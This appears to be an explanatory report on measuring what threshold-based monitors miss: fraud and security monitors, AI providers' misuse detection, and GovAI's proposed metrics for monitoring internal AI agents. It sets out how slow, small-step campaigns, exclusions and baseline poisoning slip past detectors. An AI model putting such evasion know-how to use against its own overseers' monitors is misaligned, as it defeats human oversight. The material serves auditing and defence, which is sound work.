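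OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works on content kept in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of the activity but do not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share more, for instance to appeal a decision.

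On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design, developed with more than 100 organisations, that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitors examine a rolling window of activity and send any flags directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The company planned to introduce the system in stages during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use two of the covered models with zero data retention, which presumably meant losing some detection across requests. The 30-day rule still applied to ineligible organisations.

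Customers at first had to take OpenAI's privacy claims partly on trust. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that, until OpenAI published the technical paper it had promised for September, outsiders could not check whether its system traced patterns without staff reading the content. OpenAI has since listed the system as an option in its developer documentation.

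Customers who store Claude logs in their own cloud also take on the work of reviewing alarms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A customer's own analysts may recognise legitimate work more quickly than an outsider would. But Anthropic still runs the detection, so a threshold that suits a large bank could produce more alarms than a smaller firm can review. Separate storage may also make it harder to link the parts of a campaign that uses accounts at several organisations, since each customer would hold only some of the evidence.

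## Ways to measure what a threshold misses

An alert queue contains only events that crossed the threshold, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of the harm from events that stayed below it. Auditors can estimate that harm by sampling events that raised no alarm, planting artificial cases, reviewing exclusions, and searching old records again with a better detector. These methods fail in different ways, so a good audit uses several.

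### Sampling events that raised no alarm

Banks test many of their models by comparing forecasts with what later happened. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a 2021 handbook for bank examiners, explained that this may be impossible for money-laundering models because nobody can measure how much suspicious activity there was. It said that banks commonly use below-threshold testing instead, and compare the share of misses in the sample with the level of risk they have decided to accept.

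The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026. The replacement guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Some other authorities still ask for testing. *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the United Arab Emirates' central bank (CBUAE), tells institutions to test their monitoring end to end before and after introducing it, and to aim for a review at least once a year.

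Often the sample contains no harmful events. If a share p of the silent events is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who finds no harmful events in n checks can be 95% confident that the harmful share is no more than about 3/n.

Suppose auditors check 3,000 of 10 million silent events and find no harm. At 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of the events, or 10,000, could still be harmful. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6 divided by the number of events checked, which is about 0.15%, or 15,000 events.

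If the monitor caught 100 harmful events in the same period, a limit of 10,000 missed events means its detection rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Auditors would have to check 150,000 events and find none harmful to show that no more than 200 of the 10 million were harmful, the base rate in Axelsson's example. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 25,000 hours.

Auditors can learn more from the same number of checks by dividing the events into score bands. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million events scored just under the threshold. A random sample of 3,000 from all the events would include only about six from this band, and even if all six were harmless, up to 39% of the band, or 7,900 events, could still be harmful. If the auditors instead draw 600 events from the band and find no harm, the upper limit on harmful events is 3/600, or 0.5% of the band, which is 100 events. This rule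 of three works for any subgroup, and drug-safety researchers apply it to patients of one age or sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The other 2,400 checks now cover the remaining 9.98 million events, so the limit there rises slightly, to about 12,500. Sampling by band is much better for testing whether lowering the threshold a little would catch anything, but it does not tighten the limit on total harm. On the normal-curve model, only about 3% of harmful events with a shift of 1 standard deviation would fall in this band, and most slow harm would be below it.

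When the sample does contain harm, auditors need a range as well as an estimate. Three harmful events among the 600 would suggest about 100 in the band, but the 95% range runs from about 20 to 290. This range comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022) recommends it for small shares because the usual approximations become inaccurate there.

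Vis's thesis, written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, also covers how to search for a suitable threshold. Bisection needed the fewest reviews on three synthetic data sets, each with 20 candidate thresholds. Analysts review 264 transactions below the middle candidate, decide whether the share of misses is acceptable, discard the half of the candidates that this rules out, and repeat. The search takes at most five rounds, or about 1,300 reviews, compared with nearly 5,300 to test every candidate.

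All these limits hold only if reviewers recognise harm when they see it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful events, the limit doubles to 6/n. Auditors can measure the share that reviewers recognise by mixing known harmful cases into the sample without telling them.

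### Reviewing whole accounts and periods

Reviewers who sample single events and find none harmful still cannot put an upper limit on harm that is visible only across a sequence of events. Vis gives the example of a group whose members each deposit a modest sum in their own accounts and later send it to the same account abroad. A reviewer who saw one deposit at a time would mark each as harmless.

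Random sampling of events would also rarely find such a campaign. If the campaign consists of 200 events among 10 million, a sample of 3,000 has a 6% chance of including any of them.

To find slow threats, auditors can sample accounts instead of events and read everything each account did over a long period. Suppose the 10 million events come from 100,000 accounts, and auditors read the full history of 300 accounts and find no harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1%, so up to 1,000 accounts could still be harmful. The sample size is 300, even though the auditors read about 30,000 events, because events from the same account are not independent.

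Auditors can also group accounts into bands by adding up each account's scores over the period, then sample more heavily from the accounts with the highest totals. If they read 300 of the 2,000 accounts with the highest totals and find nothing, probably no more than about 20 of the 2,000 are harmful. An account can reach this band without ever having a high score, so this band is a better place to look for slow harm than the band of events just under the threshold.

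Auditors who read whole accounts need records that cover a long enough period for the harm to show. Three months of records might contain only a quarter of a year-long theft. Reading whole accounts also fails when a campaign uses many accounts for a few events each, unless auditors first group accounts that share a device, an address or a recipient.

### Seeded tests and the detection table

A sample can show how much harm a monitor is missing now, but not what it would miss if someone tried something new. In a seeded test, auditors insert artificial harmful cases into real or simulated traffic and count how many the monitor detects. For slow threats, each case has to be a whole campaign:

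1. Copy the histories of real accounts that auditors believe are harmless.
2. Choose a size for each harmful step and a number of steps, and add them to the copies.
3. Run the copies through the complete monitor, with its current threshold, exclusions and filters.
4. Record whether each campaign raised an alarm, and after how many steps.
5. Repeat for other sizes and numbers of steps, and include some copies with no harm added.

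The results form a table of detection probabilities. The table below shows the results a perfectly accurate test would give for the memoryless monitor in the opening example, which has a threshold of 3.89 and 50 reviews a day.

| Size of step (standard deviations) | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps for a 50% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harm added) | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 13,900 |
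| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 29% | 1,990 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 18% | 85% | 360 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 24 |
| 3 | 19% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 4 | 54% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

The last column gives the boundary of the blind region at 50%. Auditors can draw this boundary by plotting step size against number of steps, marking the number of steps at which half of the campaigns of each step size raise an alarm, and joining the points. Campaigns that fall below the curve, because their steps are too small or too few, are in the blind region. With steps of 1 standard deviation, the region includes every campaign shorter than about 360 steps.

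The first row shows how many alarms would have happened anyway. Of the campaigns with 1,000 steps of 0.5, 29% raise an alarm, but so do 4.9% of the copies with no harm.

A real test estimates each probability from a limited number of runs. With 100 runs per cell, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Software can do most of the testing, because nobody has to read a campaign that raised no alarm.

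### Worst-case loss

The detection table counts all missed campaigns equally, although a thief who takes $50 a thousand times does far more damage than one who takes it ten times. Auditors can correct this by also reporting the average loss before the first alarm. The table below gives this loss at two false-alarm budgets, assuming that each standard deviation of shift corresponds to $100 stolen per step and that a campaign stops at its first alarm or after 1,000 steps.

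| Stolen per step | Average loss with 50 reviews a day | Average loss with 500 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $23,400 | $14,700 |
| $50 | $42,200 | $17,600 |
| $75 | $50,700 | $13,500 |
| $100 | $44,400 | $9,100 |
| $200 | $6,800 | $2,000 |
| $300 | $1,600 | $800 |

The largest figure in each column is close to the worst case for that budget, about $51,000 with 50 reviews a day and $18,000 with 500. Managers can weigh the difference against the cost of the extra reviewers, which they couldn't do with a detection rate alone. The comparison uses the same idea as Urbina and colleagues' curve of undetected deviation for industrial plants, but in money.

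The most damaging step size changes with the budget, so auditors have to retest a range of sizes whenever the threshold moves. Averages also hide the worst outcomes. With 50 reviews a day, about 15% of the campaigns that take $100 per step would finish all 1,000 steps and steal $100,000. An organisation that could not survive such a loss should set its limit on that figure instead of the average.

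The main weakness of seeded tests is that artificial cases may not resemble real ones. In *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin criticise earlier tests of detectors for tampered electricity meters because each used only one type of attack. A detector that does well on the type its designers had in mind can still do badly on other types.

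Real background data solves part of the problem. *Evaluating Detectors on Optimal Attack Vectors That Enable Electricity Theft* (2018) used electricity consumption records from Ireland and generation records from the United States, Australia and France, so the harmless variation was real. Realistic harmful cases are harder to create. Auditors can base them on past cases, but only on those that somebody found. They can also ask experienced staff to pick out the artificial cases from a mixed set. If the staff succeed easily, the monitor may be detecting the same giveaways, and its measured detection rate is probably too high.

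For this reason, a failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. A monitor that misses a simple, steady campaign that auditors wrote in an afternoon will probably miss a real one of the same size, but catching it shows only that the monitor can catch similar campaigns.

### Which exclusions to review first

A detection table shows the effect of an exclusion only if a seeded campaign matches it. Exclusions therefore need their own review, but a large rule set can contain thousands of them, and most were reasonable when somebody wrote them.

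*The Exclusion Ratchet* proposes ordering exclusions by two questions that a reviewer can answer from the text of the rule: how much the exclusion covers, and whether an ordinary program could match it or would need special privileges on the computer. The table shows how the study's 5,336 file and folder values divided into four groups. About 5% fit none of them.

| | Names a single file | Covers a whole folder or a broad pattern |
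|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program could match it | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Matching it takes special privileges | 18.4% | 13.3% |

Reviewers should start with the 657 values that are broad and open to any program, because these silence the most activity and do the least to restrict who benefits. They can leave the 984 narrow, protected values alone. The study also suggests giving every new exclusion a review date. When maintainers removed an exclusion, they did so within a year 76% of the time and almost never after two years, so an older exclusion is unlikely to be reviewed again unless something forces a review.

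Auditors can check whether the activity a rule excludes is harmless by applying the rule to stored records with the exclusion removed. They cannot tell from the rule's text alone, because the answer depends on what the organisation runs. Suppose the rule would have raised 40,000 more alarms in 90 days, and the backup program that prompted the exclusion accounts for 39,700 of them. Reviewers can read the other 300 events, which nobody meant to silence, and then narrow the exclusion to the backup program.

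An audit can still miss exclusions stored outside the rules. Since August 2024, Sigma has allowed maintainers to put exclusions in separate files that apply to many rules at once, and alert software often has its own settings for suppressing repeat alerts. U.S. Bank's 90-day pause after each alert was an exclusion of that kind. Even a complete audit covers only activity that would otherwise have raised an alarm, so it misses harmful activity with low scores.

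### Searching stored records again

An organisation that keeps its records can run an improved detector over old activity and have reviewers read what it flags that the old detector did not. The search happens once and has no urgent deadline, so the organisation can spread the reviews over months and use a lower threshold than would be practical on live traffic. It can also measure how long each newly found campaign went undetected, because the records show when the campaign began.

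The overlap between the two detectors gives a rough estimate of how many harmful accounts both missed. Suppose the live monitor found 40 harmful accounts and the new search found 50, including 20 of those 40. The search therefore found half of the monitor's accounts. If it also found half of the others, there were about 100 in total. The two detectors together found 70, so both missed about 30.

This estimate assumes that the detectors' misses are unrelated. Quiet campaigns are harder for almost any detector to catch, so the true number is probably higher. If both detectors score events one at a time, both could miss every slow campaign without changing the estimate. A search is most informative when the new detector works differently from the old one, for example by adding up evidence over months.

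A search also cannot cover records that the organisation deleted after 30 or 90 days, and it can miss records that nobody thought to include, as Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents did.

### What GovAI asks AI developers to report

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines which figures AI companies should publish about their internal monitoring. It covers monitors that read records of AI agents' work after the agents have acted.

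OpenAI and Anthropic both use seeded tests for this, and GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about such monitoring. Neither had published enough for outsiders to judge how well its monitoring worked. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the artificial cases, but not how many of those cases reached a person. Later filters can discard cases that the first monitor flagged, so few could reach a person even if most were flagged.

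GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of seeded cases that the whole system sends to human reviewers
- the share of those cases that the reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks a company would act on. If it monitors 90% of its agents' work, 80% of seeded cases reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the company would act on about 54% of similar attacks. Publishing only the 80% would make its monitoring look much more effective. Separate figures for each type of use matter because a company could monitor 90% of the work overall but none of one type.

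The fifth recommendation is to make the seeded cases resemble attacks a company might face, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise. For slow threats, the seeded cases would have to be campaigns spread over many records, and the company would have to measure the time lag from the first harmful step. A lag measured from the last step could look short even if the campaign had run for a year.

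### An audit of an invented payment monitor

A hypothetical payment company has 100,000 business accounts, each making about 100 payments a quarter. Its memoryless monitor has a threshold of 3.89 and raises about 480 false alarms a quarter, nearly as many as its staff can review. Auditors first compare the company's ledger with the monitor's log and find that 400,000 of the quarter's 10 million payments never reached the monitor. These payments came from a business the company bought two years earlier.

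The auditors then apply the other methods. The ranges in the table are for 95% confidence.

| Method | What the auditors checked | What they found | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-threshold testing | 600 of the 20,000 payments just under the threshold | 3 harmful payments | About 100 in the band (20 to 290) |
| Whole accounts | A year of activity in 150 of the 1,000 accounts with the highest total scores | 4 harmful accounts | About 27 in the group (10 to 65) |
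| Exclusion review | 300 of 1,500 payments that an exclusion for payroll providers silenced by mistake | 6 harmful payments | About 30 silenced (13 to 60) |
| Seeded campaigns | Up to 400 payments each, or one year | Greatest loss at about $100 per payment | $28,000 lost on average |
| Seeded alarms | 40 alarms from seeded campaigns, given to reviewers unmarked | Reviewers escalated 30 | 75% escalated |
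| New search | A year of stored records, with 500 payments flagged for review | 12 harmful accounts, 3 already known | Live monitor caught 25% of them (5% to 57%) |

The estimates overlap, so the auditors cannot add them up. Some of the 100 harmful payments in the band may belong to the 27 harmful accounts, and the new search may have found several of the same accounts. The results also affect each other. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of real alarms and the thief carries on, the worst-case loss rises from $28,000 to about $31,000.

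At ten minutes per payment and an hour per account, the reviews take about 390 hours. The staff spend about 320 hours a year on the monitor's false alarms, so an audit this thorough would need extra people or have to be spread over several years.

The company can also use these results to decide what to fix first. Sending the 400,000 missing payments through the monitor would add only about 20 false alarms a quarter. Reviewing all 1,500 payments that the payroll exclusion silenced by mistake would take 250 hours and find about 30 harmful ones, or one every 8 hours. Lowering the threshold to cover the whole band would take more than 3,300 hours and find about 100, or one every 33 hours. Reading the 1,000 accounts with the highest totals would take about 37 hours per harmful account found, but one such account could contain hundreds of harmful payments that the company would otherwise have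 to find one by one.

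## Ways to catch slow threats without more false alarms

An organisation that cannot hire more reviewers can still change how it uses the false alarms it already tolerates. It can also limit the damage from threats it never detects.

| Remedy | Effect on slow harm | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several time windows | Adds up weak signs over short and long periods | Higher threshold for sudden harm | Theory, network records, satellite data |
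| Random audits | Gives every act some chance of review | Reviewers check very few acts | Arithmetic, analysis of automated checks |
| Budgets weighted by damage | Lowers the threshold where losses would be largest | Weaker detection elsewhere | Arithmetic, a payments benchmark |
| Hard limits | Cap the loss | Some legitimate use stops | Arithmetic, provided the limit holds |
| Cheap AI review | Allows a lower first threshold | Wrongful blocks and accusations remain | Mixed |

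### Several time windows at once

A time window is the stretch of recent events whose scores a monitor adds together. A monitor can run several windows at once, with short ones for sudden harm and long ones for slow harm, and split one false-alarm budget among them. In the opening example, a false positive rate of 0.005% required a threshold of 3.89 standard deviations. If ten windows split that rate equally, each gets 0.0005%, and its threshold rises only to about 4.42. Extreme scores become rare so quickly on a normal curve that this small increase removes nine tenths of a window's false alarms.

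A 3,000-event window would detect the attack of 3,000 events with a shift of 0.1 each about 86% of the time, compared with 94% if it had the whole budget. The loss is larger for sudden harm, where a single event with a shift of 4 would raise an alarm 34% of the time instead of 54%. An organisation can reduce that loss by giving half the budget to single events and splitting the rest among the nine longer windows. It would then detect the single event about 48% of the time and the slow attack about 82% of the time.

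Nobody knows an attack's length in advance, but the windows don't have to match it closely. If each window is four times as long as the one before, the best window loses at most about 29% of the signal. The 3,000-event attack would fall mostly in a window of 4,096 events, which would detect it about 61% of the time at a single check.

*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) shows why relying on a single window is risky. A window of 50 events quickly found a shift of 1 standard deviation but missed one of 0.2 standard deviations. The paper's algorithm gives the same result as running every window length, and can process a million observations in less than a second on an ordinary computer. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks a small set of past moments, spaced closely for recent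 events and further apart for older ones. The number of moments grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, so computing power and memory are rarely the obstacle. The software can also simulate harmless data to find the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

Astronomers have caught real events by searching over more time windows. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (Dilillo, Ward and colleagues, 2023) describes satellites that watch for brief flashes of high-energy radiation. In its first two years, a detector on the Fermi satellite found 491 bursts, at least 83 of them on timescales that an earlier detector had not tested. Most of those 83 were long bursts. In simulations that kept the threshold at five standard deviations, searching over every window produced more false alarms than the older methods did, so an operator with a fixed false-alarm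 budget would have to raise the threshold.

### Correlated noise and drifting baselines

These calculations assume that harmless scores are independent and that their average never changes. Long windows are very sensitive to both assumptions. The table shows six of the ten windows, each with a threshold of 4.42. The last column gives the false positive rate if the harmless average rises by 0.02 standard deviations and nobody corrects for it.

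| Window length (events) | Steady shift with an even chance of detection | False positive rate after a rise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.42 | 0.0005% |
| 16 | 1.10 | 0.0007% |
| 256 | 0.28 | 0.002% |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.09% |
| 65,536 | 0.017 | 76% |
| 262,144 | 0.009 | Nearly 100% |

The longest windows can detect very faint harm, but they also detect equally faint changes in ordinary business, so an organisation should lengthen its windows only as far as it can keep the baseline accurate. The choice is simpler for an account with ten events a day, because even 4,096 events would take more than a year to collect.

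Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested detectors on four simulated robots whose sensor readings became gradually less accurate. For one robot, the normal prediction errors were so noisy that detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no corruption. Detectors generally missed corruption that grew more slowly than a certain rate, with rare exceptions, and almost always detected corruption that grew faster.

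Correlated noise causes a similar problem. With the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, harmless totals would cross the 4.42 threshold about a thousand times as often as the budget allows. Raising the threshold to get back within the budget would cut detection of the 3,000-event attack from 86% to about 11%. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that its detector always raised an alarm when it wasn't adjusted for correlation.

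A monitor can recover some of this loss by modelling the correlation. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on three sets of measurements from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 observations. They set every detector to a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million observations.

| Data set | Changes found, assuming independent noise | Changes found, modelling the correlation |
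|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 4,030 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,697 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,890 |

Fan and colleagues had no record of the true changes, so some of the extra detections could be false. Even if all 4,030 changes were real, that would be about one alarm for every 200 observations, and someone would still have to work out which ones mattered. The method also needs enough training data. In simulations with strong correlation and a short training record, it did worse than the detector that ignored correlation.

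### Baselines that adapt to the harm

Monitors usually handle drift by continually relearning what is normal from recent activity. This reduces false alarms, but slow harm then becomes part of the baseline. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker could move such a baseline. Their detector averages the last n data points and flags any new point more than a fixed distance from the average.

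In the worst case, i harmful points can move the average by i/n times that distance. If the detector never discards old data, they can move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) times that distance. With n = 1,000, moving the baseline by five times the distance takes 5,000 harmful points in the first case and about 147,000 in the second. Keeping all the old data is therefore much safer, but it also makes the baseline adjust very slowly when a customer's business really changes.

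Kloft and Laskov also found a limit that holds however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the average movement cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) times the distance, or 0.11 times the distance for a 10% share. An organisation can use this result by building one baseline from many similar accounts, so that no single account has much influence. A baseline learned only from an account's own history gives no such protection against the person who controls the account. However, a shared baseline fits each account less well because accounts differ.

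Tests on recorded traffic suggest that an attacker can make a detector miss more attacks by gradually changing the traffic it learns from. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learned normal traffic on an American research network. It missed 4% of simulated attacks when its training data was clean, and about half after an attacker had increased traffic by 5% a week for three weeks.

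Another defence is to keep a second baseline that recent activity cannot change. A bank could compare each account with its behaviour a year ago as well as last month, and have a person approve any large change. For overcharging, Srivastava and Paul suggest using the seller's advertised price as the baseline, because a patient seller could shift it only by changing the price for every buyer. Fixed baselines raise more alarms about legitimate change, so they also need a share of the false-alarm budget.

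### Random audits

A random audit ignores scores, so an attacker cannot avoid it by acting more slowly or taking less each time. If reviewers check each event with probability r, the chance that they check at least one of n harmful acts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose the team in the opening example used all 50 daily reviews on events chosen at random from its million daily events. Then r is 0.00005, and reviewers would check at least one of 1,000 harmful acts about 5% of the time. The chance would reach 95% only after about 60,000 acts. A thief who committed four a day would take 60 working years to commit that many.

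The same 50 reviews usually catch more when they go to the highest-scoring events than to random ones. The memoryless monitor raised an alarm on 85% of campaigns in which each of 1,000 steps increased the score by 1 standard deviation. Its rate fell to 4.9%, the same as for random audits, only when the steps had no effect on the scores. Random audits do better when harmful events score lower than ordinary ones, are covered by an exclusion, or never reach the monitor.

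Random checks are therefore more useful as a supplement. Moving five of the 50 reviews to random checks would raise the threshold from 3.89 to about 3.92 and lower detection of single events with a shift of 4 by only about one percentage point. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for heavily automated AI research. It points out that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the audited work fails. If only 1% failed, a 99% chance would take 459 audits, so auditors would need signs of risk to help them choose what to audit.

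Auditing whole accounts gives the reviewer more evidence than checking single events, but it takes longer. Suppose the million daily events come from 100,000 accounts, and reading an account's history takes two hours instead of the ten minutes needed for one event. The same staff time covers about four accounts a day, or 1,000 a year. A thief's account has a 1% chance of review in a year, while random checks of single events have about a 5% chance of including one of the thief's 1,000 acts.

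Reviewing whole accounts can still be better than reviewing single events, because the reviewer also has to recognise the harm. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful accounts but only 5% of harmful events, the yearly chance of detection is 0.8% for accounts and 0.25% for events. Reviewing single events becomes better once reviewers can recognise more than about 16% of the harmful ones. Neither method finds many thieves at this staffing level, so most account reviews should still go to the accounts with the highest total scores.

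More reading does not help if the evidence is missing, as with the sellers who charged for a premium service and delivered a cheaper one. A reviewer may also see only one harmless-looking part of a scheme that uses many accounts, or a long record of file access that the employee's job could explain. In these cases the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a test of the delivered service or a manager's description of what the job required.

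### How long a random audit takes to find harm

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) includes recognition in its analysis of random auditing. The paper examines a system that registers AI agents and decides which agents may contact each other. If an intruder takes over the server that makes these decisions, the server might let forbidden contacts through. Auditors therefore make test requests whose correct answers they know. For example, they register two agents that may not communicate and check that the server keeps them apart.

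Let α be the probability that the server misbehaves on a request, and q the probability that a check recognises the misbehaviour. If auditors make m independent checks every δ seconds, then

expected time to detection = δ / [1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ].

Laws and colleagues used four checks every 15 seconds and set q, the share of misbehaviour that checks recognise, to 1 because the auditors know the right answers. A server that misbehaved on 1% of requests would last a little over six minutes on average before being caught, and one that misbehaved on 0.01% would last about ten hours. If checks recognised only a tenth of the misbehaviour, both times would be about ten times as long.

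The formula shows why automated tests can succeed where human audits struggle. If reviewers check 50 events a day and four in every million are harmful, they will take 5,000 days on average to find one, even if they recognise every harmful act they read. Automated tests work only for rules with a known correct answer, and they use computing capacity. In this system, auditing cut the number of requests the server could handle by about 15%.

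The analysis also assumes that the server treats auditors like other users, so auditors need ordinary accounts and unpredictable timing. Even then, they could miss harm aimed at a few particular users. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026) describes another trade-off in timing checks of stored data. Waiting lets more corruption build up, so the next sample is more likely to find it, but the damage continues in the meantime.

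### Budgets weighted by damage

If all events have the same false positive rate, most reviews go to the most common kinds of event. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily events, such as changes to a supplier's bank details, could each cause a serious loss, and the other 990,000 could not. With a threshold of 3.89 for every event, the 10,000 serious events produce one false alarm every two days, and the minor events take up 99% of the false-alarm budget.

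Giving each group 25 reviews a day changes the thresholds to 2.81 for serious events and 4.05 for minor ones. With no extra reviews, detection of serious harm with a shift of 3 rises from 19% to 58%, while detection of minor harm with the same shift falls from 19% to 15%. In principle, the organisation should keep moving reviews between groups until the last review in each would prevent the same expected loss.

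Sometimes no individual event is worth a review. In the payment data that Srivastava and Paul used, the median payment was $0.007, so a $1 review cost 143 times as much. Running their detectors on the test traffic cost $138, mostly for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at $0.10 per review, the total cost was 1.3 times the value of the payments. With $1 reviews, the detectors would break even at a median payment of about $0.05. They conclude that, for very small payments, a person should review an agent only after enough evidence has built up against it.

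If an organisation weights each event by its own value, a slow theft of many small amounts gets even less attention than it would without weights. The organisation should weight each account by how much someone could take through it before being stopped. An employee who can read every customer file deserves more of the budget than one who can read ten, even if both open the same number today. Laws and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, with the most expensive protection reserved for those with the most privileges. Such weights depend on estimates of damage, and an attacker may switch to targets the organisation has rated as minor.

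### Hard limits

A hard limit, such as a spending cap or a maximum number of files per day, blocks any activity beyond a fixed amount. It reduces the loss without identifying anyone. A thief who stays within the limit can continue indefinitely, but the organisation can calculate the most they could take in any period.

The length of the period a cap covers matters a lot for slow harm. Suppose each of 100,000 accounts spends an average of $1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $100, and daily totals are independent and normally distributed. The table compares caps for different periods, each set three standard deviations above average spending for that period. Each cap would block about 135 ordinary accounts per period.

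| Period of the cap | Cap | Most a thief could add in a year | Growth that would bring average spending up to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $1,300 | $110,000 | 30% |
| 30 days | $31,600 | $20,000 | 5.5% |
| One year | $370,700 | $5,700 | 1.6% |

Caps over longer periods leave less room for both theft and legitimate change, because random variation partly cancels out over time. A business that grew by 6% would go over its 30-day cap in most periods, and would have to stop spending or ask for a higher limit. Reviewing those requests can take up the staff time that the cap was supposed to save, and if staff approve them automatically, the cap no longer restricts anyone.

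Limits on access and data volume have similar drawbacks. A company can let employees open only the files for cases assigned to them, which would prevent someone from slowly collecting the rest, but it would also delay a colleague who had to take over a case in an emergency. A cap on data volume works poorly when one short document could do most of the damage.

Limits are most valuable when harm can happen before a monitor has enough evidence to detect it. One of Hong's simulated robots often fell over about 25 steps after its readings began to drift, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data. That robot was unstable even with almost no corruption, but any monitor that needs time to add up evidence has the same weakness. The system that Laws and colleagues studied limits how long an agent's permission lasts and how many requests it covers. They also showed that a compromised server could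 hand out extra permissions, so limits can fail if whatever enforces them is compromised.

### Whether cheap AI review makes budgets irrelevant

If an AI model can review an alarm for a cent, the limit of 50 reviews a day largely disappears for the first look. A company could pay $500 a day for AI review of 50,000 alarms, which would allow a false positive rate of 5% and a threshold of 1.64. The first stage would then pass on 99% of single events with a shift of 4, and 26% of those with a shift of 1, up from 0.2%.

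The gain lasts only if the AI reviewer can separate the harmful events from the harmless ones. To send people no more than 50 of the 50,000 daily false alarms, it could wrongly pass on only 1 harmless case in 1,000. The language model that Srivastava and Paul tested as a judge of agents' reasoning had a false positive rate of 13.3%. At that rate, about 6,650 false alarms a day would still reach people. More capable models will probably do better, especially if they can read months of records or, as the clustering monitor did, related accounts.

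Low-cost AI review therefore works best when a false alarm leads only to more automated checking. When an alarm blocks a payment, stops an AI agent's work or leads to an employee being accused of theft, a mistake does far more harm than the extra work of reading the alarm. If an AI reviewer judged all 100,000 accounts every month and wrongly froze 1 in 1,000, about 100 innocent customers a month would lose access to their money. Many would complain, and staff would have to hear their appeals.

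Even with cheap AI review, an organisation needs a separate false-alarm budget for each action it takes. It could allow thousands of false alarms a day when the only response is a longer look at the records, a few hundred when it asks a customer to confirm a payment, and very few when it freezes an account. If the harm is slow, the organisation has time to work through these steps, because waiting a few more days for better evidence usually adds little to the loss.
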